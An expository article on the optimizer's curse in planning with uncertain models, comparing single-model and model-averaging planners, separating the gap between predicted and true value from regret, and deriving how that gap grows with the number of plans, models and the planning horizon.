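# The optimizer's curse in planning with uncertain models

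## Plans, candidate models and predicted value

Planning under model uncertainty means choosing a course of action without knowing exactly how the world will respond. The planner may be a person, a firm or a piece of software. It usually works from a model, a description of the world precise enough to predict the result of each course of action. Models are built from limited data, so they may be wrong. A planner that treats one model as true and picks the action that scores highest under it will, on average, get less than it predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

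The natural remedy is to list the models that could be true, give each a probability, and choose the plan with the highest average predicted value, weighted by those probabilities. Whether this eliminates the optimizer's curse depends on exactly what one wants to eliminate.

### The parts of the problem

A *plan* is anything the planner can choose: a single action, a sequence of actions, or a policy, which is a rule giving an action for each situation. A *candidate model* is a hypothesis about how the world responds to plans, complete enough to determine the value of every plan. The *model class* is the set of candidate models the planner considers. $V(a, m)$ is the value of plan $a$ if model $m$ is true, or the expected value if the outcome still depends on chance. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) uses the same ingredients, in the tradition of the statistician Abraham Wald: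 a set of actions, a "state space" of every state of the world the planner believes possible, and a function giving the welfare from each action in each state.

A robotics problem in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) illustrates these terms. A simulated robot must drive to a goal without touching hazards. The only candidate model is a neural network, trained on logged data, that predicts what each action will lead to. A plan is a short sequence of actions, and its predicted value is the sum of the rewards that the network predicts along the way plus a learned estimate of the rewards after that. One of the planners begins by sampling six rounds of 512 sequences, so it considers thousands of plans. The robot carries out the first action of the chosen plan and then plans again.

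The *predicted value* of a plan is the value the planner assigns to it before acting. Its *true value* is the average value it delivers in the real world. The *gap* is the chosen plan's predicted value minus its true value, and the *expected disappointment* is the average gap over many such decisions. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) instead uses "out-of-sample disappointment" for the probability that a plan falls short of its estimate by any amount. *Regret* is the true value of the best available plan minus the true value of the chosen one.

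The gap between prediction and return is not enough on its own to determine its cause. For instance, Younger's estimate of the value beyond the planned steps is deliberately an upper expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to higher values, because the planner should do better than whoever collected the data. Some of the excess of prediction over return could come from that choice rather than from the search.

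Before seeing any data, the planner gives each candidate model a probability, called the *prior*. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the *posterior* by shifting probability toward the models under which the observed data were more likely.

All of this assumes that one of the candidate models is true. A model class that does not contain the truth is *misspecified*. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, observe that formal work often follows Wald in assuming that the correct model is among the candidates, and they think this assumption is often questionable. If no candidate is correct, a prior probability of 0.3 for a model cannot be the planner's belief that the model is correct. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a paper on climate policy, suggests interpreting it as the belief that the model is the best approximation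 among the candidates.

### Two planners

The *single-model planner* picks one candidate model, treats it as true and maximises under it. If $\hat m$ is the model it picked and $A$ the set of plans, its choice is

$$a_{\text{single}} = \arg\max_{a \in A} V(a, \hat m),$$

where "arg max" means the plan at which the expression is largest. The value it predicts is $V(a_{\text{single}}, \hat m)$. Manski's name for this is "as-if optimization", since the planner acts as if its estimate were accurate. Econometricians also say "two-step" or "plug-in", and *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) adds "certainty-equivalent" to the list.

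The *whole-class planner* commits to no model. It weights every candidate model by its probability $p(m)$, which is the posterior once there are data, and maximises the weighted average value over the model class $M$:

$$a_{\text{whole}} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{m \in M} p(m)\, V(a, m).$$

Its predicted value is that weighted average for the plan it chose.

Planning with a single model is common practice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys research that learns decision policies from data, and finds that judging a policy by a model's own estimates is the default. Three of the surveyed papers (6%) acknowledged that their parameters were uncertain and optimised against the worst parameters in the neighbourhood of their estimates. One reason to use a single model is that maximising under it is much easier than averaging over many. Manski accepts that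 this is convenient but denies that convenience justifies it. He also rejects the usual theoretical defence, that the estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate, because a planner has to act on the sample in hand. A good fit to the data does not protect the planner either. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimising against even a highly accurate model can produce a policy whose predicted value is far above its true value.

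### Four models and five plans

A toy case with $K$ equally likely candidate models, exactly one of which is true, illustrates the difference. A safe plan yields 5 in every model. For each model $i$, a specialist plan yields 10 if that model is true and 0 otherwise. The payoffs for $K = 4$ are as follows.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
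| Specialist 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Specialist 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Specialist 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

The single-model planner has no evidence favoring any of the models. Suppose it picks model 3. In that column, specialist 3 is worth 10, the safe plan 5 and the other plans 0, so the planner takes specialist 3 and predicts 10. If it faces the same choice many times, and each model is true in a quarter of the cases, it receives 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.5. The whole-class planner uses the last column instead, so it takes the safe plan, predicts 5 and gets 5.

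The safe plan is not the best plan under any of the four models, so a planner that uses only one model will never choose it. A planner has to compare several columns to see its merit. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane published a case with the same structure in 2010, known as the miners paradox. Ten miners are trapped in either shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and water is rising. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If neither is blocked, both shafts half fill and one miner dies. Most people would block neither, although this is certain not to be the best action given where the miners actually are.

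### Why the gap is not the regret

In the toy case, the single-model planner forecasts an average value of 10 but earns 2.5, so the average gap between its forecast and its result is 7.5. Its regret, which compares its result with what another plan would have earned, is 2.5, because always taking the safe plan would have earned 5.

The regret figure depends on the benchmark, and authors use different ones. Manski measures regret in each state against the best action for that state. Some specialist always yields 10, so by his definition average regret is 7.5 for the single-model planner and 5 for the whole-class planner. (The 7.5 equals the gap only because, in this example, the planner's forecast of 10 happens to match what the right specialist yields.) The regret figure of 2.5 uses a less demanding benchmark, the best plan that someone who knew the table but not the true model could have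 followed throughout.

In the miners dialogue that Pruss (2011) discusses, an informed adviser corresponds to Manski's benchmark. You propose to leave both shafts open and save nine, and the adviser replies that you ought to block shaft A, which will save all ten. Your plan saves one fewer life than the best plan given the adviser's knowledge, but it loses nothing relative to the best plan given what you could have known. *Regret* without further qualification means this second quantity. The choice of benchmark hardly matters for comparing planners. The whole-class planner comes out ahead by 2.5 either way, and *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) cites as well known the general result that minimising expected regret ranks actions exactly as maximising expected value does.

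A planner can have a large gap and no regret at all. Suppose some data arrive and the posterior for model 1 rises to 0.7, with 0.1 left for each of the others. Specialist 1 is now worth 7 on average, more than the safe plan, and both planners take it. Both receive 7 on average. The single-model planner predicted 10, though, and the whole-class planner predicted 7, so one has an average gap of 3 and the other has none, with identical behaviour and zero regret on both sides. (This also shows that averaging is not timidity: the whole-class planner gambles as soon as one model's probability passes one half.)

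In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) tabulate the simulated expected disappointment for a choice among three alternatives as the distance between the alternatives' true values grows. Expected disappointment is highest, at 0.85, when the three are equally good and no choice can be a mistake. At a separation of 3.0, where a wrong choice would lose a lot of value, the planner chooses correctly 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

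An error common to every plan has a similar effect. If a model overrates all five plans in the toy case by 3, the gap grows by 3 but the choice stays the same. For this reason, *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use learned visual models, splits each plan's predicted cost into the real cost and an error, and counts only the part of the error that varies from plan to plan.

### Two sets that both go by the name "candidates"

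In *Search or Scoring?*, the candidates are plans. The planner generates $N$ of them and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) uses "candidate" for models instead. It compares selecting one causal model with averaging over a "candidate model space", and its argument for averaging assumes that the true model is in that space. "The effect gets worse with more candidates" can therefore refer to more plans or more models.

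The toy case shows how differently the number of plans and the number of models affect the gap between predicted and actual value. Suppose the four models remain but specialists 2, 3 and 4 are removed, and the single-model planner picks its model at random. Three times in four it picks a model that has no specialist, takes the safe plan and receives the 5 it predicted. In the remaining quarter it picks model 1, chooses the specialist and predicts 10. Its average gap falls from 7.5 to about 1.9. If instead all five plans remain but models 3 and 4 are removed, the planner always finds a specialist for the model it picked and predicts 10. It is right half the time, so the average gap is 5. Extra plans give the search more chances to find one whose predicted value is too high, while extra models, if they are equally plausible, make the planner less likely to pick the right one.

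The whole-class planner averages each plan's score over the models, but it still searches the plans and reports the highest average it finds.

### What "removing the curse" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and a method can succeed on one and fail on another.

The narrowest version requires only that the average gap between predicted and actual value be zero. A stricter version requires predictions to be *calibrated*, meaning right on average at every level, so that plans predicted to be worth 5 average 5 and plans predicted to be worth 10 average 10. Overestimates at one level can't offset underestimates at another. Neither version requires good decisions. If the single-model planner in the toy case kept choosing specialist 3 but predicted 2.5 instead of 10, its average gap would be zero, but it would still give up 2.5 in value every time. Simeone similarly notes that a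 forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always reports the overall frequencies is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about the particular case.

Someone who cares about results will want lower regret instead. To reduce regret, the planner has to choose differently, because a more modest forecast does not reduce regret by itself. In the toy case, the whole-class planner has an average gap of zero and a regret of zero. Averaging also closes the gap in general, provided that the probabilities are right and the class contains the true model.

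The last reading requires safety whichever model is true. The whole-class planner ends up with a guaranteed 5 only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the safe plan yields 2 instead of 5, a specialist is still worth 2.5 on average, so the whole-class planner chooses one, predicts 2.5 and averages 2.5. Its average gap and its regret are both zero, but it gets nothing in three cases out of four. A planner designed to guarantee an outcome would instead use the rule Manski lists as maximin, which chooses the plan whose worst outcome across the models is best. That planner takes the sure 2 and gives up half a point on average.

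## Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a planner's estimates are unbiased, so that for any given plan its overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the long run. The planner will still get less than it predicts on average, because it chooses the plan with the highest estimate, and a plan is more likely to have the highest estimate when the planner has overestimated it.

### The basic inequality

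Let $v(a)$ be the true value of plan $a$ and $\hat v(a)$ its predicted value. For the single-model planner, $\hat v(a)$ is $V(a, \hat m)$, the plan's value under the model the planner picked. Each prediction is the true value plus an error that averages zero:

$$\hat v(a) = v(a) + \varepsilon(a), \qquad E[\varepsilon(a)] = 0.$$

$E$ is the average over many repetitions in which the true values stay the same but the data, and therefore the errors, vary. Let $a^*$ be the truly best plan and $\hat a$ the plan the planner chooses, which is the one with the highest prediction.

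The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out in much the same way. The chosen plan has the highest prediction in every repetition, so its average prediction is at least that of $a^*$. The errors have no influence on which plan is truly best, so the average prediction for $a^*$ is simply its true value. And no plan is truly worth more than $a^*$, so the chosen plan's average true value can't exceed $v(a^*)$. In symbols:

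$$E[\hat v(\hat a)] \;\ge\; E[\hat v(a^*)] \;=\; v(a^*) \;\ge\; E[v(\hat a)].$$

The left end is the average value the planner predicts, the right end is the average value it gets, and the difference is the expected disappointment. The errors can have any distribution, differ in size from plan to plan and depend on each other. The proof uses the assumption of zero average error only for the plan $a^*$, and it would still hold if the planner overrated that plan on average.

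The same reasoning applies to a policy. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, considers a planner that may face any of several situations, with two options in each. Choosing the better-looking option each time is sensible, but averaging the estimates for the chosen options overstates the value of the whole policy. The errors don't cancel across situations, because selection pushes the estimate up in every one. Gelman stresses that the "curse" is the optimistic estimate, and that the decisions need not be bad.

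### Inflation and regret

The middle term of the inequality, $v(a^*)$, divides the gap into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\hat v(\hat a) - v(\hat a)}_{\text{gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat v(\hat a) - v(a^*)}_{\text{inflation}} \;+\; \underbrace{v(a^*) - v(\hat a)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

Inflation is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the truly best plan. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive this identity for experiments in which a firm compares several treatments, such as versions of a web page, and adopts the winner. They call the gap the "selective" winner's curse and the inflation the "global" one.

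Regret is never negative here. Inflation can be negative in a single case, but its average can't be negative if the errors average zero. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same inequality to a planner that picks the decision that did best in its own data, and relates the resulting optimism to overfitting, a model's tendency to fit noise in its training data.

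As Berman and colleagues point out, regret depends only on which plan the planner chose, so correcting the forecast alone doesn't change it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* argues that existing corrections have this limitation, because they give a more accurate value for an ineffective policy but can't help anyone find a better one.

The identity holds if any other benchmark replaces $v(a^*)$, because the benchmark cancels. In the toy case, for example, the single-model planner's average gap of 7.5 splits into 5 of inflation and 2.5 of regret when the safe plan is the benchmark. When the true values are fixed numbers, the natural benchmark is the plan with the highest true value.

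### How large the gap is

In Smith and Winkler's example, three plans are all truly worth 0, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Since the plans are equally good, all of that 0.85 is overestimation. It scales with the errors, so if their standard deviation is \$1 million, the chosen plan falls short of its estimate by about \$850,000 on average.

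They then move the plans apart, giving them true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. As $\Delta$ grows, the best plan wins more often, and a plan that wins every time has an average gap of zero. The table shows some of the corrected gaps that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, after a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed that those printed in the 2006 paper were wrong. The last two columns split the corrected gap into its parts, which one can calculate exactly for normal errors.

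| Separation $\Delta$ | Gap as printed in 2006 | Corrected gap | Chance of picking the best plan | Inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At a separation of 1.0, for example, the planner picks the middle plan about 22% of the time, with a regret of 1, and the worst plan about 5% of the time, with a regret of 2. Its average regret is therefore 0.32.

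The printed figures agree with the inflation column to within 0.01 at all sixteen separations in the correction. The original simulation seems to have compared the highest estimate with the value of the best plan instead of the value of the chosen plan, and so left out the regret. (Smith and Winkler mention only an error in the simulation model.) At a separation of 2.0, the true gap is about four times the printed one.

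As the plans move apart, inflation falls steadily, but regret rises at first. It starts at zero, because choosing wrongly is impossible when the plans are equal, peaks at about 0.33 near a separation of 0.8, and then falls as mistakes become rare. By a separation of 2.0, regret makes up three quarters of the gap, although the planner picks correctly 92% of the time. A large gap can therefore be harmless if the plans are nearly equal, while a small gap between very different plans may come from occasional serious mistakes.

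### One wrong model, many wrong values

A planner that computes every value from the same model won't have independent errors, though they are convenient to assume. If the model is wrong about one thing, it will be wrong about every plan that depends on it. Smith and Winkler mention ways of developing an oil field, which may all rest on one estimate of how much oil is there.

Shared errors can shrink the gap between the chosen plan's estimate and its true value. In an example that Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler, two plans are equally good, and the planner is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. The planner picks the plan with the higher estimate, so the chosen plan's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If both estimates are always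 too high or too low together, the chosen plan's estimate is too high only half the time, and the average gap is zero. If one estimate is always too high when the other is too low, the planner overestimates the chosen plan every time.

A shared mistake is harmless only if it affects all the plans equally. Suppose an oil field holds 10 units of oil. A small rig is worth the number of units, minus 5, and a large platform is worth three times the number of units, minus 25, so both are truly worth 5. The planner is equally likely to estimate 8 or 12 units.

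- With an estimate of 12, the rig looks worth 7 and the platform 11. The planner builds the platform and gets 6 less than it predicted.
- With an estimate of 8, the rig looks worth 3 and the platform −1. The planner builds the rig and gets 2 more than it predicted.

The average gap is 2, even though the planner's estimates of the oil and of each plan are right on average. A single source of error pushes the estimates for both plans in the same direction. The gap arises because the platform depends more on the oil, and the planner chooses the platform only when it has overestimated the oil.

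A model with a few uncertain parameters can predict the outcomes of thousands of plans. The errors in those predictions won't all be independent, but some plans will depend heavily on whichever parameters are overestimated, and those plans will rank highest.

### Values that are wrong before any choice

So far the predicted value of each plan has been right on average. When the planner computes values from an estimated model, even that may fail. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, study this for a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. The system is always in one of a finite number of states. Each action earns a reward and leads to the next state with certain probabilities. For a fixed policy, the value of starting in each state is

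$$Y = (I - \alpha P)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, $R$ lists the expected rewards, and $\alpha$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the planner knows $P$ and has an estimate of $R$ that is right on average, its estimate of $Y$ is right on average too, because $Y$ is linear in $R$. But $Y$ is not linear in $P$, so errors in the transition probabilities don't cancel out.

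Suppose a customer pays 1 now and, after each payment, stays to make another with probability $p$. Without discounting, the expected total is $1/(1-p)$, which is 10 if $p$ is 0.9. If the planner is equally likely to estimate $p$ as 0.85 or 0.95, the estimate is right on average, but the total it implies is 6.67 or 20, which averages 13.33. The planner therefore overestimates the value by a third on average, even without choosing between plans. If the customer instead costs 1 each time, the same errors make the average estimate too low, at −13.33 instead of −10.

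If this kind of bias makes the planner overrate the truly best plan on average, the expected disappointment is at least as large as that overrating. If it makes the planner underrate the best plan, the proof of the basic inequality fails, and the planner may even do better than it predicted.

Mannor and colleagues measured both effects with data from a mail-order clothing company that decided at each mailing date which customers to send a catalog. They sorted customers into 64 states by time since last purchase, number of items bought and average price paid. They treated the model estimated from all 1.72 million customers as the truth and compared it with models estimated from parts of the data.

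The bias was negligible for the company's existing policy. The policy's true value, averaged over the states, was \$28.54, and the average estimate from 250 subsamples was \$28.65. The difference was not statistically significant. The bias grows when the distant future counts for more. In a related test, it rose from 0.12% of the value at a discount factor of 0.5 to 2.38% at 0.996.

Optimising the policy had a much larger effect. Mannor and colleagues computed the policy that looked best on about 1% of the data, then valued it again using data they had not used to choose it. The first estimate was higher by an average of 6.3% of the best achievable value of \$33.59. The overestimate was about \$2.10, or two fifths of the \$5.05 by which the truly best policy beats the company's existing one.

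With 20% of the data, the average gap was 1.59% of the best achievable value. Inflation accounted for 0.72 percentage points and regret for 0.87, so more than half of the gap was profit that the company would have given up. Mannor and colleagues recommend using separate data to correct the forecast, but they have no general solution for the regret, because it reflects information the planner doesn't have.

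### When some plans are harder to judge than others

In Smith and Winkler's three-plan example, every estimate is equally accurate, so a planner who has only the estimates to tell the plans apart can do no better than to pick the highest. The forecast for that plan still needs correcting. When some estimates are less accurate than others, the plan with the highest estimate may not be the best choice, because large errors are more likely to produce a winning estimate.

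Suppose a raffle winner can choose one prize. One is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each. The winner finds these hard to judge, so the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of 4. All the errors are independent and average zero.

With one widget available, the winner prefers it to the book about 1.5% of the time. The winner prefers one of the widgets 13% of the time when there are ten, and 68% of the time when there are a hundred. The highest estimate among a hundred widgets averages about 11, which is more than the book is worth. The winner loses 9 whenever it takes a widget instead of the book, so with a hundred widgets its average regret is 6.2 and its prize is worth 3.8 on average. If all the estimates were as accurate as the one for the book, the winner would almost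 never choose a widget, even with a hundred available.

Better information about the good option can make the choice worse if the winner compares all the estimates at face value. If the winner's estimate of the book were as inaccurate as those of the widgets, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4, it would take the book 41% of the time instead of 32%. An accurate estimate of the book stays close to 10, which is often too low to beat the highest widget estimate, while a poor estimate will sometimes be 14 or 15.

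The winner could avoid this by discounting its estimates of the widgets more than its estimate of the book, as Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment does. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would improve the forecast, but the winner would still choose the same widget.

The optimizer's curse is relevant to any planner that learns from records of past decisions, because those records contain plenty of data on common actions and little on rare ones. In Mannor and colleagues' approximation, the error in a policy's estimated value shrinks as the number of observations of its least-observed action grows. A policy that relies on a rarely tried action therefore tends to have a less accurate estimate than one that sticks to familiar actions. A planner that searches for the highest predicted value will tend to favor such policies unless it accounts for the difference in accuracy.

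### Earlier accounts and the winner's curse

Others had noticed the effect before Smith and Winkler, who credit two earlier works. In 1974 K. C. Brown published a two-page note on why firms seem to overestimate the revenue from their investment projects. A firm turns down projects whose estimates come out low, so the ones it adopts will look overestimated even if the estimates as a whole were fair. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and J. G. March analysed what they called "postdecision surprise", the difference between how a decision turns out and what the decision maker expected. Gelman, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, published a similar analysis in 2007, developed independently of Smith and Winkler.

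The winner's curse in auctions is a better-known related effect, which E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell described in a petroleum engineering journal in 1971. Several companies bid for something worth the same to all of them, such as the right to drill for oil, but none knows its value. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the value and may pay too much. The mathematics is similar, and many authors, including Berman and colleagues, now use "winner's curse" for both effects.

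The optimizer's curse can affect a single planner comparing its own estimates, whereas the winner's curse requires competing bidders. The economist Alex Imas, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Nobel Laureate Richard Thaler's New Take on the Classic Winner's Curse*, explains the winner's curse as a failure to consider that the other bidders are probably just as smart. Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, notes that it can't occur if all the bidders are rational, since each would allow for what winning implies about its own estimate and bid less.

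Overestimating also harms a planner less directly than it harms an auction winner, who pays for the overestimate through a higher bid. It harms the planner only if it leads to a worse plan or to spending money the planner won't have.

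## How the gap grows with the number of plans and models

Comparing more plans widens the gap slowly but without a fixed limit. Considering more models widens it only to the extent that they make the planner less likely to pick the right one. If the planner picks a model because its forecast is attractive, searching over both plans and models widens the gap more than either search would alone.

### More plans under one model

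Suppose $n$ plans have the same true value, and the planner's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, so the gap is the largest of the $n$ errors. The average gap is $0.85\sigma$ for three plans, as in Smith and Winkler's example, $1.54\sigma$ for 10, $2.51\sigma$ for 100 and $3.24\sigma$ for 1,000. Going from 10 plans to 100 adds more than going from 100 to 1,000, because very large normal errors are rare.

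A short argument limits the growth. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all the errors. Together with Jensen's inequality, this means that for any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda E[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{\lambda \max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big[e^{\lambda \varepsilon_i}\big] \;=\; n\, e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

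Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves $\ln n/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$ on the right. This is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma$, which gives

$$E[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent or the plans to be equally good. The gap is the error in the chosen plan's estimate, which can't exceed the largest error, so $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ limits the average gap in every such case. It also limits the average regret, because the gap is inflation plus regret and average inflation is never negative. (*Search or Scoring?* derives a limit on regret twice as high. The factor of two is unnecessary when the error for the truly best plan averages zero.)

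The table gives the average gap for equally good plans, in multiples of $\sigma$.

| Number of plans | Independent normal errors | Limit $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Normal errors with correlation 0.75 | Independent double exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.25 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.62 | 4.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 2.43 | 9.69 |

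Adding a plan can also shrink the gap, which is largest when all the plans are equally good. If a new plan is truly worth $10\sigma$ more than each of the thousand equally good plans already on the list, it will be chosen almost every time, and the average gap will fall from $3.24\sigma$ to nearly zero.

The fourth column shows the effect of shared errors. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of $r$, each error is the sum of a part common to all plans and an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$. The common part averages zero and doesn't affect the choice, so the average gap is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times what it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.75, the gap is half as large, so 100 plans produce about the same gap as six independent ones.

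Real planners can have large shared errors. For the robot-arm tasks in *Search or Scoring?*, about half of the squared prediction error was common to all the plans compared on a task, so only the other half can make the gap grow as the search gets larger.

Equal correlation between every pair of plans is a simplification. In the oil field example, the platform's value depended more on the uncertain quantity of oil than the rig's did. When every plan's value depends on the same few parameters, the number of parameters limits the gap, however many plans there are. Suppose a model has $d$ parameters whose true values are all zero, and the planner estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation $\sigma$. A plan is a set of weights whose squares add up to 1, and its value is the weighted sum of the parameters. There are infinitely many plans, all truly worth zero, and each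 plan's estimated value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The planner will choose weights proportional to the errors, and the gap will be the length of the error vector, which averages slightly less than $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With ten parameters the average is $3.08\sigma$, less than for a thousand plans with independent errors. With 10,000 parameters it is about $100\sigma$, so the limit is of little use to a planner that uses a large neural network.

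The gap also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Double exponential errors, in the last column, are usually small but occasionally much larger than normal errors with the same standard deviation. They produce a slightly smaller gap with three plans but almost twice the gap with a million, because the gap grows in proportion to $\ln n$ rather than $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Some distributions produce much larger gaps. If the errors follow Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap is about $8\sigma$ for 1,000 plans and grows roughly as the cube root of $n$, so a thousand times as many plans make it about ten times as large.

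Heavy-tailed errors are plausible for a learned model, because it tends to be accurate near its training data and may be badly wrong elsewhere. A wide search will include some plans from the regions where it is badly wrong.

### More models, with one fixed before planning

A single-model planner that settles on its model before looking at any plans doesn't search the models for high values. It is exposed to the chance that its model is wrong. If the probabilities of the models are right, the average gap is

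$$\big(1 - p(\hat m)\big)\,\big(V(\hat a, \hat m) - \bar V\big),$$

where $p(\hat m)$ is the probability that the chosen model is true and $\bar V$ is the chosen plan's average value under the other models, weighted by their probabilities.

In the toy case, the specialist is worth 10 if the chosen model is true and 0 otherwise, so the gap is $10(1 - p(\hat m))$. With $K$ equally likely models, this is $10(1 - 1/K)$, or 5 for two models, 7.5 for four and 9 for ten. The gap never exceeds 10, and going from ten models to a thousand adds only 0.99.

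The number of models doesn't affect the gap by itself. If there are a thousand models but the chosen one has a probability of 0.95 given the data, the gap is 0.5, a tenth of the gap with two equally likely models. Splitting a model into fifty near copies wouldn't change the gap much either. Each copy would have a lower probability, but the other copies would predict nearly the same value for the plan, so $\bar V$ would rise and offset the lower probability.

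Regret also grows with the number of models, $K$, but starts lower than the gap. The specialist earns $10/K$ on average and the safe plan earns 5. With two models, regret is therefore 0, even though the planner predicts twice what it gets. Regret rises to 2.5 with four models and 4 with ten.

### Choosing the model for its forecast

An analyst who wants a project approved may try several models and keep the one that makes the project look best. If each of $K$ models has its own independent errors for each of $n$ plans, the analyst is picking the highest of $Kn$ estimates. With ten models and 100 plans, the average gap is $3.24\sigma$, the same as with 1,000 plans under one model. It would be $2.51\sigma$ if the analyst had picked one of the models for its fit to the data. The upper limit on the average gap becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2(\ln K + \ln n)}$, so trying ten times as many models raises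 it as much as considering ten times as many plans.

This is the extreme case. Models fitted to the same data will share many of their errors, and two models that make identical predictions count as one.

The toy case shows the effect if the specialists yield 7, 8, 9 and 10 under their own models and nothing under the others. A planner that picks a model at random predicts 8.5 on average and gets 2.1, a gap of about 6.4. A planner that picks the model with the best forecast always predicts 10 and gets 2.5 on average, a gap of 7.5.

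Some learning algorithms deliberately choose the most favorable model. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a strategy called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The algorithm keeps every model that is still plausible given the data and plans with the one that predicts the highest reward. Either the plan earns a large reward, or it falls short and the algorithm can soon rule the model out. The forecasts are too high by design, and the algorithm uses the disappointing results to choose what to try next. A planner that acts only once can't benefit in this way.

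### Policies and long horizons

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Mannor and colleagues' catalog problem, with 64 states and two actions, has $2^{64}$ policies, about 18 billion billion. The limit on the gap is only about $9.4\sigma$ because it depends on the logarithm of this number. However, $\sigma$ tends to grow with the planning horizon.

In 2015 Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis proved a bound that includes both effects. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for a planner that knows the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities from $N$ observations of each action in each state. The rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $\alpha$ is the true discount factor. The planner may use a smaller discount factor, $\beta$. With probability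 at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

$$\frac{\alpha-\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2SU\,|\Pi_\beta|}{\delta}}.$$

$S$ is the number of states, $U$ is the number of actions, and $|\Pi_\beta|$ is the number of policies that would be optimal, at discount factor $\beta$, for at least one set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from shortsightedness, which is zero if $\beta$ equals $\alpha$. The second is the loss from errors in the model. If $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, half of the second term also bounds the gap, because the proof bounds the error in every policy's value at once.

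The horizon has a much larger effect on this bound than the number of policies. In a problem with ten states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, going from a single policy to all 1,024 raises the second term by 43%. Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99, which extends the planner's effective horizon from 10 steps to 100, multiplies that term by 100 with the number of policies unchanged. The term grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon has more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error affects the rewards at more later steps.

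Arumugam and colleagues applied the bound to randomly generated problems of this size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. With fewer than about 50,000 observations of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at $\beta = 0$, which means ignoring the future completely. It is lowest at $\beta = \alpha$ only above about 900,000 observations. Even then the guarantee is weak, because at $\delta = 0.05$ it allows a regret of about 46 out of a largest possible total reward of 100.

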